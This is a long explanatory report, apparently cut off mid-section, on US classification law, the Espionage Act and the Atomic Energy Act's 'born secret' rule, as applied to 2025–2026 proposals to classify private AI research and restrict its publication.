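# Classifying AI research: proposals to make some AI findings secret and to punish their publication

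## What classification is and who can be punished for publishing secrets

Classification is a formal government decision to keep information secret by limiting who may see it and who may pass it on. In the United States, most classified information is the government's own, such as war plans, intelligence reports and the designs of weapons it has paid for. A company or university that discovers something with its own people and money can ordinarily publish it, even if the discovery would help an enemy.

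*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper by staff of two AI safety organisations, describes a scheme that would change this for AI research. Certain agencies could classify AI research done outside government, and publishing it would then bring consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. The aim is to keep dangerous methods from rogue actors, meaning people, groups or states that would use them to do serious harm.

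The United States has no general law against publishing classified information, and nearly everyone prosecutors charge with disclosing it had promised to keep it secret.

### How the government classifies information

Most of the rules come from a presidential order, Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009 and which federal regulations still treated as the governing order in July 2026. It sets three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". At every level, the official classifying the information must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must not classify the information,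 but the order gives nobody a right to take that question to court.

The initial decision to classify information is limited to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials to whom these people delegate the power in writing. Under the order, they are known as original classification authorities. An employee who summarises a secret document in a new report does not need this authority, because the employee only carries the existing markings forward.

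The official must also find that the information fits one of eight subject categories. AI research could easily fit several of them. One covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, another includes cryptology, and a third covers the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. An official may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", or use classification to restrain competition. Secrecy normally lasts ten years, or up to 25 if the official decides that the information is sensitive enough.

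To see classified information, a person must have a security clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the particular information for a government task. The government can easily discipline people who have signed the agreement, but it can do very little to people who have not.

### Why a private laboratory's findings fall outside

An official may classify information only if the United States government owns it, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it. This further condition is the most important one for AI research. The White House repeated it in the order's definition of "information," which covers only knowledge or documents with that connection to the government.

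Suppose a company with no government contracts finds a cheap way to train a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The Secretary of Defense cannot classify the finding under the order, because the government does not own it, did not commission it and does not control it. This is true even though the Secretary has the authority to classify, the subject fits a category, and the Secretary can describe grave damage from disclosure.

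The order does not define "control," and the word seems open to broad reading, but the agencies' own rules suggest that an agency cannot gain control of a dangerous finding just by announcing it. A Department of Defense manual, last changed in January 2025, covers independent research by contractors and individuals who had no access to related classified information. The department may not classify the results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them or the researcher asks for classification. Researchers who believe their results may need protection are supposed to guard them and submit them for a decision. But if a researcher then refuses to go through the clearance process, and the government acquires no interest in the work, the department may not classify it.

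The rule for contractors across government is, if anything, narrower. Under *Classification*, in the official online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor already had access to, and only if the government owns at least part of it or controls it. The rule keeps an exception for Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, which Congress extended to private work by statute.

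An older NASA rule, *Proprietary information* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, dealt with research proposals that the agency had declined to fund and would have wanted to classify, but could not because they were outside government jurisdiction. Instead, NASA would advise the contractor why safeguarding the information would be appropriate.

AI research can still be classified. Work that a laboratory does for the government under a contract meets the condition, and so does the government's own research. In June 2026 the White House ordered several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The government can keep the results secret. A company that measured the same capability independently, without access to the classified work, would be free under the executive order to publish what it found, even if the government had classified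 the same finding.

Other laws can still restrict a private finding. A secrecy order can stop an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application, and export controls can require a licence to send technical information abroad. Each has its own conditions, and neither makes the finding classified.

### Insiders and outsiders

In this report, an insider is someone who received classified information through a government job or contract and signed an agreement to protect it. An outsider is someone who made no such agreement, such as a reporter who receives a leak or a scientist who has never worked with classified material.

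The government ordinarily deals with careless or disloyal insiders through administrative penalties. Under the White House's order, these include reprimand, suspension without pay, removal from the job and loss of access to classified information, which can end the career of someone whose work depends on a clearance. The penalties apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees, for both negligent and deliberate disclosure.

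Agencies have good reasons to stop there. A prosecutor may have to persuade a jury and discuss the secret in open court, while a supervisor who withdraws an employee's access does not have to do either. During the Second World War, officials considered prosecuting the *Chicago Tribune* over a story which suggested that the United States had won the Battle of Midway because it could read Japanese codes. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea 2023), a report for Congress by two of its legislative attorneys, recounts that Japan did not change its codes, and that the War Department then asked for the case to be dropped because a trial would have drawn attention to what the newspaper had printed. The DoD's current rules reflect the same worry, and forbid its personnel to confirm that leaked information is accurate.

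An outsider has no clearance that the government could revoke and has signed no agreement that it could enforce. The government can ask a court to stop publication in advance (a prior restraint), but otherwise its main option is a criminal charge.

### Section 793: national defence information

The charge in leak cases is usually under the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917 on entering the First World War. Its most used provision is section 793 of Title 18, the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. Subsection (d) applies to people who hold the material lawfully, such as an analyst with a clearance. Subsection (e) applies to people who hold it without authority, which could include the recipient of a leak. Otherwise the two offences are much alike. The prosecution has to show that:

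1. the defendant had a document, or information, relating to the national defence;
2. the defendant willfully communicated it to a person "not entitled to receive it", or willfully kept it when the law required its return;
3. if the charge concerns information rather than a document or other object, the defendant had reason to believe that it could be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

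The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Subsection (f) sets the same maximum for people who lawfully hold such material and lose it through gross negligence.

Section 793 does not contain the word "classified". The offence depends on whether the material relates to the national defence, a phrase that the Supreme Court read broadly in 1941, and a classification marking is only evidence that the material does. Mulligan and Elsea note that courts also require the information to be closely held, and that judges have wanted some showing of potential harm, although they defer heavily to the executive branch on what is harmful.

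Section 793 also lacks the word "publishes", which appears in neighbouring sections. In 1971 Justice William Douglas argued from this omission that the section does not apply to newspapers, and added that Congress had considered and rejected an attempt to cover publication. Other lawyers think "communicates" is broad enough to include publication. The legal scholar Stephen Vladeck told Congress that the wording does not distinguish between the leaker and the hundredth person to pass the information on. Nobody has settled the question because prosecutors have rarely tested it.

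Section 793 seems to apply poorly to a private laboratory's own discovery. The laboratory holds its finding lawfully, and it is hard to say who would be "not entitled to receive" a result that no official has restricted. In a 1988 appeal over a leak to a military magazine, one judge reasoned that classification does not settle the question of harm but must settle who has authority to possess or receive the information. If that is right, the government would need the power to classify AI researchers' work, which it lacks, before it could use section 793 against them.

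### Section 798: codes and communications intelligence

Section 798, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, is much closer to what people mean by a crime of publishing secrets. Congress added it in 1951 to punish anyone who "knowingly and willfully" communicates certain kinds of classified information to an unauthorised person, publishes it, or uses it in a way that harms the United States. A defendant can be guilty without ever having held a government job or signed anything. The maximum sentence is again ten years.

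The limit is in the subject matter. The section covers only classified information about:

- the codes, ciphers and cryptographic systems of the United States or a foreign government;
- devices that governments use for cryptography or communications intelligence;
- communications intelligence activities, meaning the interception of other people's messages;
- material obtained from a foreign government's communications by such interception.

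A classified paper on missile design would fall outside this list. A classified paper on a method of training AI models would too, unless it concerned one of these four subjects.

In the U.S. Code, the section's words about prejudice to the United States, or benefit to a foreign government to its detriment, are more naturally read as applying only to "uses", not to publication. Prosecutors of a publisher would then need to prove that the publication was knowing and willful and that the information was classified and on the list, but not that it caused harm. Mulligan and Elsea instead write that any disclosure must meet the prejudice or foreign-benefit condition before anyone incurs a penalty. The section also defines "classified information" more loosely than the executive order does. Its definition covers information that an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution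 "for reasons of national security", and has no ownership condition of its own. But an agency needs authority to make the designation, and for most information that authority comes from the executive order, which has an ownership condition.

### The rest of the patchwork

Congress has passed several narrower offences around these two. The main ones differ in whom they reach and in what they protect:

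| Provision | Whom it reaches | What it covers | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793(d) | Lawful holders | National defence information | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 793(e) | Unauthorised holders | National defence information | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 794(a) | Anyone | Passing defence information to a foreign government to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life; death in some cases |
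| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Anyone | Classified information on codes and communications intelligence | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 952 | Government employees | Diplomatic codes and messages in them | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Government employees, contractors and consultants | Removing classified documents to keep them somewhere unauthorised | 5 years |
| 50 U.S.C. 783 | Government employees | Giving classified information to foreign agents | 10 years |
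| 50 U.S.C. 3121 | Mostly insiders; outsiders who set out to expose agents | Identities of covert agents | 15 years; 3 for outsiders |

Only two provisions in the table, sections 1924 and 783, apply to classified information on any subject. Neither punishes publication, and neither applies to an ordinary outsider. Section 1924 is also limited to information that the government "originated, owned, or possessed". Mulligan and Elsea write that no single U.S. statute makes every unauthorised disclosure of protected government information a crime. They contrast this with Britain's Official Secrets Act, which covers many classes of government information in one law.

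### Outsiders in court

Prosecutions of insiders who leak to the press are uncommon but well established. In the 1988 appeal mentioned above, the court upheld the conviction of Samuel Morison, who had given classified photographs to *Jane's Defence Weekly*. Some leakers have argued that they acted for the public good, but Mulligan and Elsea found no case in which a court acquitted a leaker because the public interest in the information justified the disclosure.

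They could find only two prosecutions of people who had received a leak, and none of a traditional news organisation. In 2005 prosecutors charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, lobbyists for the pro-Israel group AIPAC, with conspiring to pass on secrets that government employees had told them. The trial judge ruled that the prosecution would have to prove a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government. The government dropped the charges, reportedly because of that ruling and because a trial would have exposed classified information. Later courts have doubted that section 793 requires proof of such a purpose.

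The other defendant was Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, a website that published large collections of leaked documents. He was charged with more than publishing. Prosecutors said he had also solicited the material and helped the soldier who took it get into government computers. In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to a single Espionage Act conspiracy count, was sentenced to time already served and was freed. Neither case reached a jury, so no appeals court has yet ruled on whether an outsider can go to prison for publishing defence secrets.

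The First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, is a large part of the reason for caution. The Supreme Court has said that punishing the publication of truthful information "seldom can satisfy constitutional standards". It held in 2001 that a publisher who did nothing unlawful to get information is not liable merely because someone else obtained it illegally. People who break an obligation of trust get no such protection. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which newspapers had printed a leaked study of the Vietnam War, several justices suggested that the government might prosecute the newspapers even though it could not stop them from publishing. The Court has never decided that question. A scientist who publishes an original discovery would seem to be better protected than any of these defendants, since nobody took the information from the government.

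Two bills in Congress would have closed some of these gaps, but neither became law. In 2000 Congress passed an intelligence authorisation bill with a provision that would have made it a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, for anyone with present or past authorised access to disclose properly classified information of any kind. President Bill Clinton vetoed the bill, objecting that the provision was too broad and might chill legitimate public discussion. The SHIELD Act, introduced by a group of senators in 2010, would have applied to outsiders as well, but it would only have extended section 798 to information about human intelligence sources and methods. Neither bill would have applied to a private researcher's own unclassified results.

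### What there is to keep secret in AI research

Developers make current AI models from several ingredients, and secrecy means something different for each. A training method is the procedure developers follow to make a model, including what data they feed it, how they score its answers and how they adjust it after each mistake. People devise the method and can describe it in words and equations. A valuable improvement may take a page or two. Code is the software that carries out the method, and developers can print the important parts in a paper or post all of it online.

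Model weights are the numbers that make up the finished model. They are also information, and anyone can copy them as a computer file, but they are too numerous to print in a paper. A model with 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages at a thousand weights to the page. Readers would also learn little from them, because the numbers do not show how the developers arrived at them. Computing power, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them, is physical equipment, so readers cannot get it from a paper, though a paper can report how much a developer used.

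Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They also expect courts to find that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. A proposal to classify AI research is therefore mainly about methods and code, which researchers put in papers. Someone who reads a published method still needs chips, data and skill to turn it into a working model, while someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run them.

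## The 2025 proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher examine two ways the US government could restrain dangerous AI. It could require developers to get a license before releasing a model, or it could classify research. Alex Mark, then a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did the legal analysis and most of the writing. Aaron Scher, who mentored the project, is on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Mark and Scher offer classification as an example of what a government might do, and do not argue that it should take priority over other policies. They focus mostly on whether such a scheme would survive in court.

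### What the scheme would do

Under the scheme, the executive order's ownership condition would no longer protect a company or university that published a dangerous method. Mark and Scher write that Congress must give a new or existing agency the authority to classify, but they do not specify which.

The 2025 proposals would classify "sensitive" or "frontier" AI research, where "frontier" refers to the most capable systems of the day. Classification would control knowledge of how to make a model, whereas a licence would control the release of a finished one. If a government licensed models but left the methods public, only a lack of chips would stop people outside its reach from using those methods.

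Mark and Scher also advise against blanket bans on research. They want secrecy to focus on dangers that are direct, immediate and irreparable, because they expect courts to require this before allowing an order against publication. That standard would cover far less than all frontier research. Most people would count a method that makes training ten per cent cheaper as frontier research, but it is hard to call it an immediate threat. Twenty such methods together might put a dangerous model within a rogue actor's reach, even though none of them would meet the standard alone. The version of the scheme that is safest in court may therefore miss much of what its supporters worry about.

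### The reasons for it

Mark and Scher worry that rogue actors will misuse AI, that developers will lose control of it, and that rivalry between states will make both dangers worse. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list similar dangers, with war between great powers and "authoritarian lock-in" as separate items. They expect AI systems to substantially outperform human experts in all cognitive work soon.

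Of these dangers, secrecy would help most against misuse. A small group with few chips and no leading researchers gains a great deal from a published method, and probably has no other way to get it.

The case for classification is weaker when the risk is loss of control. The companies most likely to build an uncontrollable system first are the ones that invent the methods, and they would still have those methods after classification. Classification would only reduce the number of other developers who could make the same mistake.

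Rival states could use spies to obtain secret findings. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that AI companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, and that the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. If the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, Scher expects that outsiders would be limited to what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. That delay could be valuable if people used it to prepare defences, but it is much shorter than the decades for which governments usually keep weapons designs secret.

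Mark and Scher themselves point out a weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons. A person who learns how to build a bomb still needs materials that are very hard to get, while the physical barriers to AI development are much lower. They also cite Jack Teixeira, a guardsman who pleaded guilty in 2024 after Top Secret documents about the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms on Discord, a messaging service. Teixeira was an insider subject to the classification system's controls, which many AI researchers have never worked under.

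### What Mark and Scher leave open

Their scheme is an outline, and a legislator who wanted to turn it into a bill would have to settle several matters first:

- Which research to classify. "Sensitive" could mean a handful of techniques for breaking into computers or most of what a leading laboratory does. Scher's 2026 paper on enforcement sets the same question aside.
- Who decides, and when. An official could examine each paper and then classify it, or Congress could define a category that is secret from the moment of creation, as it did for nuclear weapons. In the first case a researcher who posts a result before any official has seen it has broken no secrecy. In the second, the researcher may have broken the law without knowing it.
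- How a researcher could appeal against a decision.
- When secrecy ends. Other people may rediscover an AI method within months, and after that the restriction binds only those who obey it.
- What happens to work that is already public. Researchers have published a large body of AI methods, with code, and readers all over the world have copies.

Mark and Scher offer a starting point for appeals and declassification. The Constitution forbids the government to deprive people of liberty or property without due process, and they think that academic researchers and their institutions would have an interest for courts to protect. Under a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, judges weigh the importance of that interest, the risk that the procedure leads to a wrong decision, and the burden that more safeguards would place on the government. Courts have let officials act before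 holding a hearing when the public was in danger, for instance to seize diseased food.

Mark and Scher suggest that the procedure could copy the declassification rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allow nuclear information to become public when this poses no "undue risk". But those rules cover when an agency may release information. A researcher who thinks the agency was wrong to restrict a paper needs a way to challenge that decision, such as a hearing before someone who did not make it and can see the classified reasons for it.

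### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher believe that no existing agency could run the scheme, and that a president could not safely create the necessary power by reinterpreting an old law. An agency has only the authority that Congress has given it, and in recent years the Supreme Court has become much stricter about how clearly Congress must grant that authority.

The main obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great political or economic significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan that pushed coal power plants to cut their output or subsidise cleaner generation. The agency relied on a law that let it set standards based on the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court held that this wording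 was not clear enough to support a restructuring of the energy market. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to licensing AI models. They think classification would also need a clear grant of authority.

Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had for four decades accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though the agency's view may still persuade them. Suppose Congress allowed an agency to classify "methods for training advanced AI models", and the agency applied this to a technique for choosing training data. Before 2024 a judge would probably have accepted that reading. Now the judge would decide whether choosing data is part of training, and the agency could lose.

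Mark and Scher think the risk of a lawsuit is too high to base a scheme on the Defense Production Act, which might otherwise let a president act without Congress. The act lets a president put defence orders ahead of private contracts, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. Joe Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked. They argue that the act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict access to something. Advanced chips could arguably count as a scarce material, they write, but anyone can copy model weights. A method that fits on two pages is even easier to copy. Mark and Scher concede that nobody challenged Biden's order in court before its revocation.

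A president could also try to delete the ownership condition, since it is in an executive order, not a statute. Officials could then mark a private laboratory's paper "Secret". But an executive order mainly directs the government's own staff. Prosecutors would need a statute to punish a private researcher who ignored the marking, and they would probably have to persuade a court that Congress meant the Espionage Act to cover research the government had no part in.

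### How long the rules would take

Even with a new law, an agency would ordinarily have to turn its powers into detailed rules, and Mark and Scher think that the usual process is too slow for AI. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules twice, and in between the public may comment. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency also needs approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more people. Mark and Scher give these times:

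| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| OIRA review of the proposed rule | Up to 90 days |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 days; 180 or more for complex rules |
| OIRA review of the final rule | Up to 90 days |
| Approval to collect information | Up to 208 days |

If both reviews take the maximum time, the first three steps take 210 to 240 days, or about a year for a complex rule, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and respond to comments. Mark and Scher's figure of 208 days seems too low. The stages they list for it add up to 268 days, and they get 208 only by leaving out the final 60-day review.

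A court can strike down an agency's rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. An agency would therefore have to document a reason for every distinction it drew between dangerous and harmless research, and revise those distinctions as methods changed.

An agency can issue rules faster by skipping public comment if the rules concern military or foreign affairs functions, or if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted a good-cause claim for 2003 rules on revoking the certificates of pilots whom the government considered security risks, even though the emergency was the attacks of September 2001. But a district court blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because it found that the health agency had claimed good cause improperly.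 Mark and Scher therefore recommend that Congress explicitly exempt the scheme from both OIRA review and public comment.

Much of this timetable fits licensing better than classification. An agency would need a general rule to define what it could classify, but not to decide on a single paper, and officials already classify government documents every day without asking for comments. The military exemption also seems more likely to apply to secrecy than to product licences. And a public consultation on which training methods are most dangerous would help rogue actors find those methods.

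But the exemptions would remove the public comment stage, when outside scientists could tell the agency that its definition was too broad or that it was about to classify something that was common knowledge in the field. The law Mark and Scher want from Congress would also have to be explicit enough about the agency's powers to satisfy courts, yet loose enough to cover methods that nobody has invented yet, because AI is advancing so quickly. They answer that Congress need not name each policy so long as the power clearly falls within the statute, but the *West Virginia* decision gives little guidance on how much detail is enough.

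### Andreessen's account of a threat to classify AI

The investor Marc Andreessen says that officials raised the same idea privately in 2024. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May and quotes him calling them "absolutely horrifying" on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast. He says he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public. He says the officials replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics behind AI if it had to. Mind Matters, a website on AI and human intelligence, quotes a January 2025 interview in which he repeated the story and again presented the threat as conditional.

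Andreessen also claimed that officials planned to allow only two or three large AI companies, which the government would control. When Weiss put a version of this claim to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he replied, "I don't think it's true", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said that his company had been in a room with the administration and other companies but had never heard anything of the kind. His denial did not address Andreessen's remark about physics.

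Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, responded to the same claim in March 2025 on *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Buchanan had met Andreessen once, remembered discussing start-ups and competition, and defended the administration's record on both. Classification did not come up there. He mentioned that the administration had published a report in about July 2024 that found no evidence yet to justify restricting open-weight models. That finding does not fit well with an imminent move to classify AI mathematics, although officials could have kept a fallback plan out of the public report.

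Andreessen's account is uncorroborated on this point, but nobody quoted here has contradicted it. If Mark and Scher are right about the law, the officials would have needed Congress to carry out the threat.

### What "similar consequences" could mean

A university researcher with no security clearance or government contract might find a way to train a model with half the usual computing power, and post the paper and code online. This is realistic because such work often doesn't need much hardware. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing power than eight H100s (a widely used AI chip) can supply. Few people own eight H100s, but many university departments could rent them.

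If Congress also passed a law along the lines Mark and Scher propose, and an agency used it to classify this kind of method, the phrase "similar consequences" would not be specific enough to determine what would happen to someone who published the method. The consequences of publishing classified information depend on who publishes it.

If the phrase refers to the Espionage Act, she could face up to ten years in prison. Mark and Scher think that sensitive AI research would probably count as national defence information, which section 793 protects. The new law would also give prosecutors an official decision about who may receive the result, which they now lack. It would probably be easy to show that she had reason to believe the method could help a foreign nation, since cheaper training helps anyone who has chips. Her best defence might be that the method was never closely held, if she had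 explained it at seminars and kept the code where her students could read it. Congress could make prosecution easier by adding AI research to the subjects in section 798, which expressly mentions publication.

Under a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, the method might have been secret from the moment she thought of it, even if no official knew it existed. The act's most serious disclosure offence requires an intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. A researcher who posts a paper to get credit for it has no such intent. A lesser offence requires only reason to believe that someone will use the information for one of these purposes, and she would be much more vulnerable to that charge. It is unclear how often prosecutors would use such a law. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors usually charge even leaks of nuclear secrets under the Espionage Act.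 In 2008, for example, they brought an espionage case against Ben-Ami Kadish for allegedly passing documents to an Israeli contact, although some of the documents contained Restricted Data.

Careless insiders usually lose their clearance or their contract. If that is what "similar consequences" means, nothing would happen to her, because she has neither. The university might lose defence grants, which could matter a great deal to its managers, and a company with large federal contracts would have even more to lose. But such penalties would not deter people who want nothing from the government, and the scheme is meant mainly for them. To deter them, a new law would have to threaten prison, or at least heavy fines.

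None of these penalties would make the method secret again. Within a day of her posting it, readers in many countries would have copies, and people who had missed the paper would learn from a trial that it was worth finding. The penalties can only work by deterring her from publishing, so she has to know beforehand that her result is classified. For most AI methods, this would be hard to know. Scher reports that many ideas which do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, and that some of the most important ones give different benefits at different scales. Neither the researcher nor an official could be sure how dangerous the method was until someone had spent a lot of money testing it.

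An agency could avoid some of this uncertainty by reviewing papers before publication. Scher lists prepublication review, sped up by software, as one way to enforce research restrictions, and would require it of "high-risk" organisations and researchers. Estimates of how many people matter to frontier AI range from thousands, counting the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. Requiring review for the smaller groups might be manageable, but it could easily miss an unknown academic with eight rented chips. A legal order to withhold her paper would also raise First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow such orders only on hard evidence of grave and immediate harm.

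### The draft treaty: restricting the work itself

A classified method still exists, and people with clearances may go on using and improving it. MIRI's draft treaty on AI would go further. *Article VIII* of the draft defines five kinds of Restricted Research:

- improvements to the methods for making frontier models that would increase their capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use;
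- training methods for scattered computers or for ordinary consumer hardware;
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, the approach behind current models;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would then label each activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and let the body inspect it. Nobody could do Banned research, and governments would have to prevent it in their territory. The treaty would also forbid governments to fund, host, teach or publish it.

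The university researcher's method falls under the first item because it makes AI development more efficient. She could continue under supervision if the body labelled such work Controlled, but if it was Banned, she would be in breach when she ran her first experiment, even if she never shared the result. The draft places its duties on governments and leaves them to set the penalties. Scher, whose work on enforcement is based on a similar 2025 draft agreement, thinks these penalties could plausibly include prison. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

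The treaty is aimed at the leading companies as much as at rogue actors, since its purpose is to stop anyone from advancing the frontier of AI. Classification would let those companies continue in secret, possibly with the government as a partner. Barnett and Scher prefer an international halt, but they also describe a US national project in which the government would race to build advanced AI and control it alone. Classification seems to fit that plan at least as well as it fits a halt. Someone who mainly fears terrorists might welcome classification, but it could increase the risk that the leading companies lose control of their systems, because outside scientists could no longer check the companies' work.

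A ban on the research itself, however, is harder to enforce than a rule against publishing, because a published paper is easy to find and an experiment on a few chips can be run in private. Scher knows of no way to find every group of computers large enough for that kind of work, and calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Enforcement may become harder as AI systems do more of the research, because they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human scientists. Scher sees one legal advantage in this shift, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than closely monitoring people.

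One of Scher's proposals would also reduce the need for secrecy. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on large, monitored computer clusters and reject any run that used a significant new method. A rogue actor who learned of such a method from a paper could then not use it on the machines where it would be most useful. The check would not cover hidden clusters, and it would require a system that does not yet exist for locating most of the world's AI chips.

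Scher also warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying them badly. Classification carries some of the same risk, since people outside the government cannot easily judge a decision when its subject and reasons are secret. Under Article VIII, researchers could at least ask the international body where the boundaries lie. The body would have to answer, and could move the boundaries at a researcher's request.

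## The Atomic Energy Act: private research that is secret from the start

Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for classifying AI research. Under the Act, a person with no connection to the government can produce information that is secret even though no official has decided to classify it. Congress passed the Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. Physicists had begun keeping nuclear research secret on their own initiative several years before the Act was passed.

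### The physicists who withheld their papers

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, showed that neutrons could split the nucleus of a uranium atom. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy, along with more neutrons that can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists soon realised that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, worried that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In February 1939 he began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results. Arvin Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, writes that most of the American and British physicists were receptive. Journal editors agreed to register papers on arrival and print them later, so physicists would still get credit for being first. But the plan failed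 that year, partly because some Americans saw no need for it and partly because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research.

A pact might not have achieved much in 1939 anyway. In March and April, groups in New York, Paris and the Soviet Union separately estimated how many neutrons fission releases, and all three found enough for a chain reaction. Quist says in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that this is typical of basic research, and that when several countries are working at the frontier of a field, an important discovery made in one will probably soon be made in another.

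The physicists had more success in 1940. Szilard withheld a paper in February, and in April an admiral told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing. In June Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. The United States was not yet at war, and no law required any of this.

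Quist thinks the most important of the withheld papers was probably one on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor the scientists had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium. The measurement showed that graphite, a common form of carbon, would be an excellent moderator. The Americans used it in their first reactors, including those that made plutonium for bombs. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and rejected graphite. They turned to heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and never had enough of it for key experiments.

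This is the best case on record for withholding a scientific result, and Mark and Scher cite it too. But the Germans' own mistake was the main setback, and secrecy only kept them from learning of it. Another German laboratory could have repeated the measurement and corrected it at any time. Even with the right number, Germany would have had to build large reactors in wartime and extract plutonium from them. The silence may have deprived Germany of the easiest route to a working reactor, but it is much harder to show that it prevented a German bomb.

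The voluntary system also failed to keep some findings secret. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, withheld a paper on making plutonium, but a group at Berkeley published a related discovery that suggested the same possibility. Britain protested the publication through its embassy.

The absence of papers also alerted the Soviet Union. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched American and British journals in early 1942 and found nothing on fission. Enrico Fermi, Szilard and other leading scientists no longer appeared in them. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the research secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. By October, the Soviet Union had a bomb project with a scientific leader.

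### What Congress made secret

After the war, many nuclear scientists wanted basic research to be free again. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have let anyone publish basic science, while a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could restrict "related technical information". But a witness told the senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and the senators gave up trying to separate them. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada made them even more cautious.

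Secretary of War Robert Patterson also told the senators that the Espionage Act did not stop private individuals from passing on militarily valuable information they had discovered themselves. Mark and Scher want to close the same gap for AI.

Congress responded by creating Restricted Data, a legal category that covers all data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons (the word "design" was added in 1954);
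- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Data stays in the Restricted Data category until the government declassifies or removes it. This reverses the ordinary rule, under which information is free until an official restricts it, because a nuclear discovery might be so dangerous that it needs protection before any official has heard of it. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase appears in the Act.

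If a physicist with no clearance works out a new bomb design at home, the notes are Restricted Data as soon as they exist. Having the idea is not an offence, but the physicist may not share it with anyone who lacks authorisation. Quist points out that the physicist could even lose the right to possess the work for lack of a clearance.

### Whether the Act covers private work

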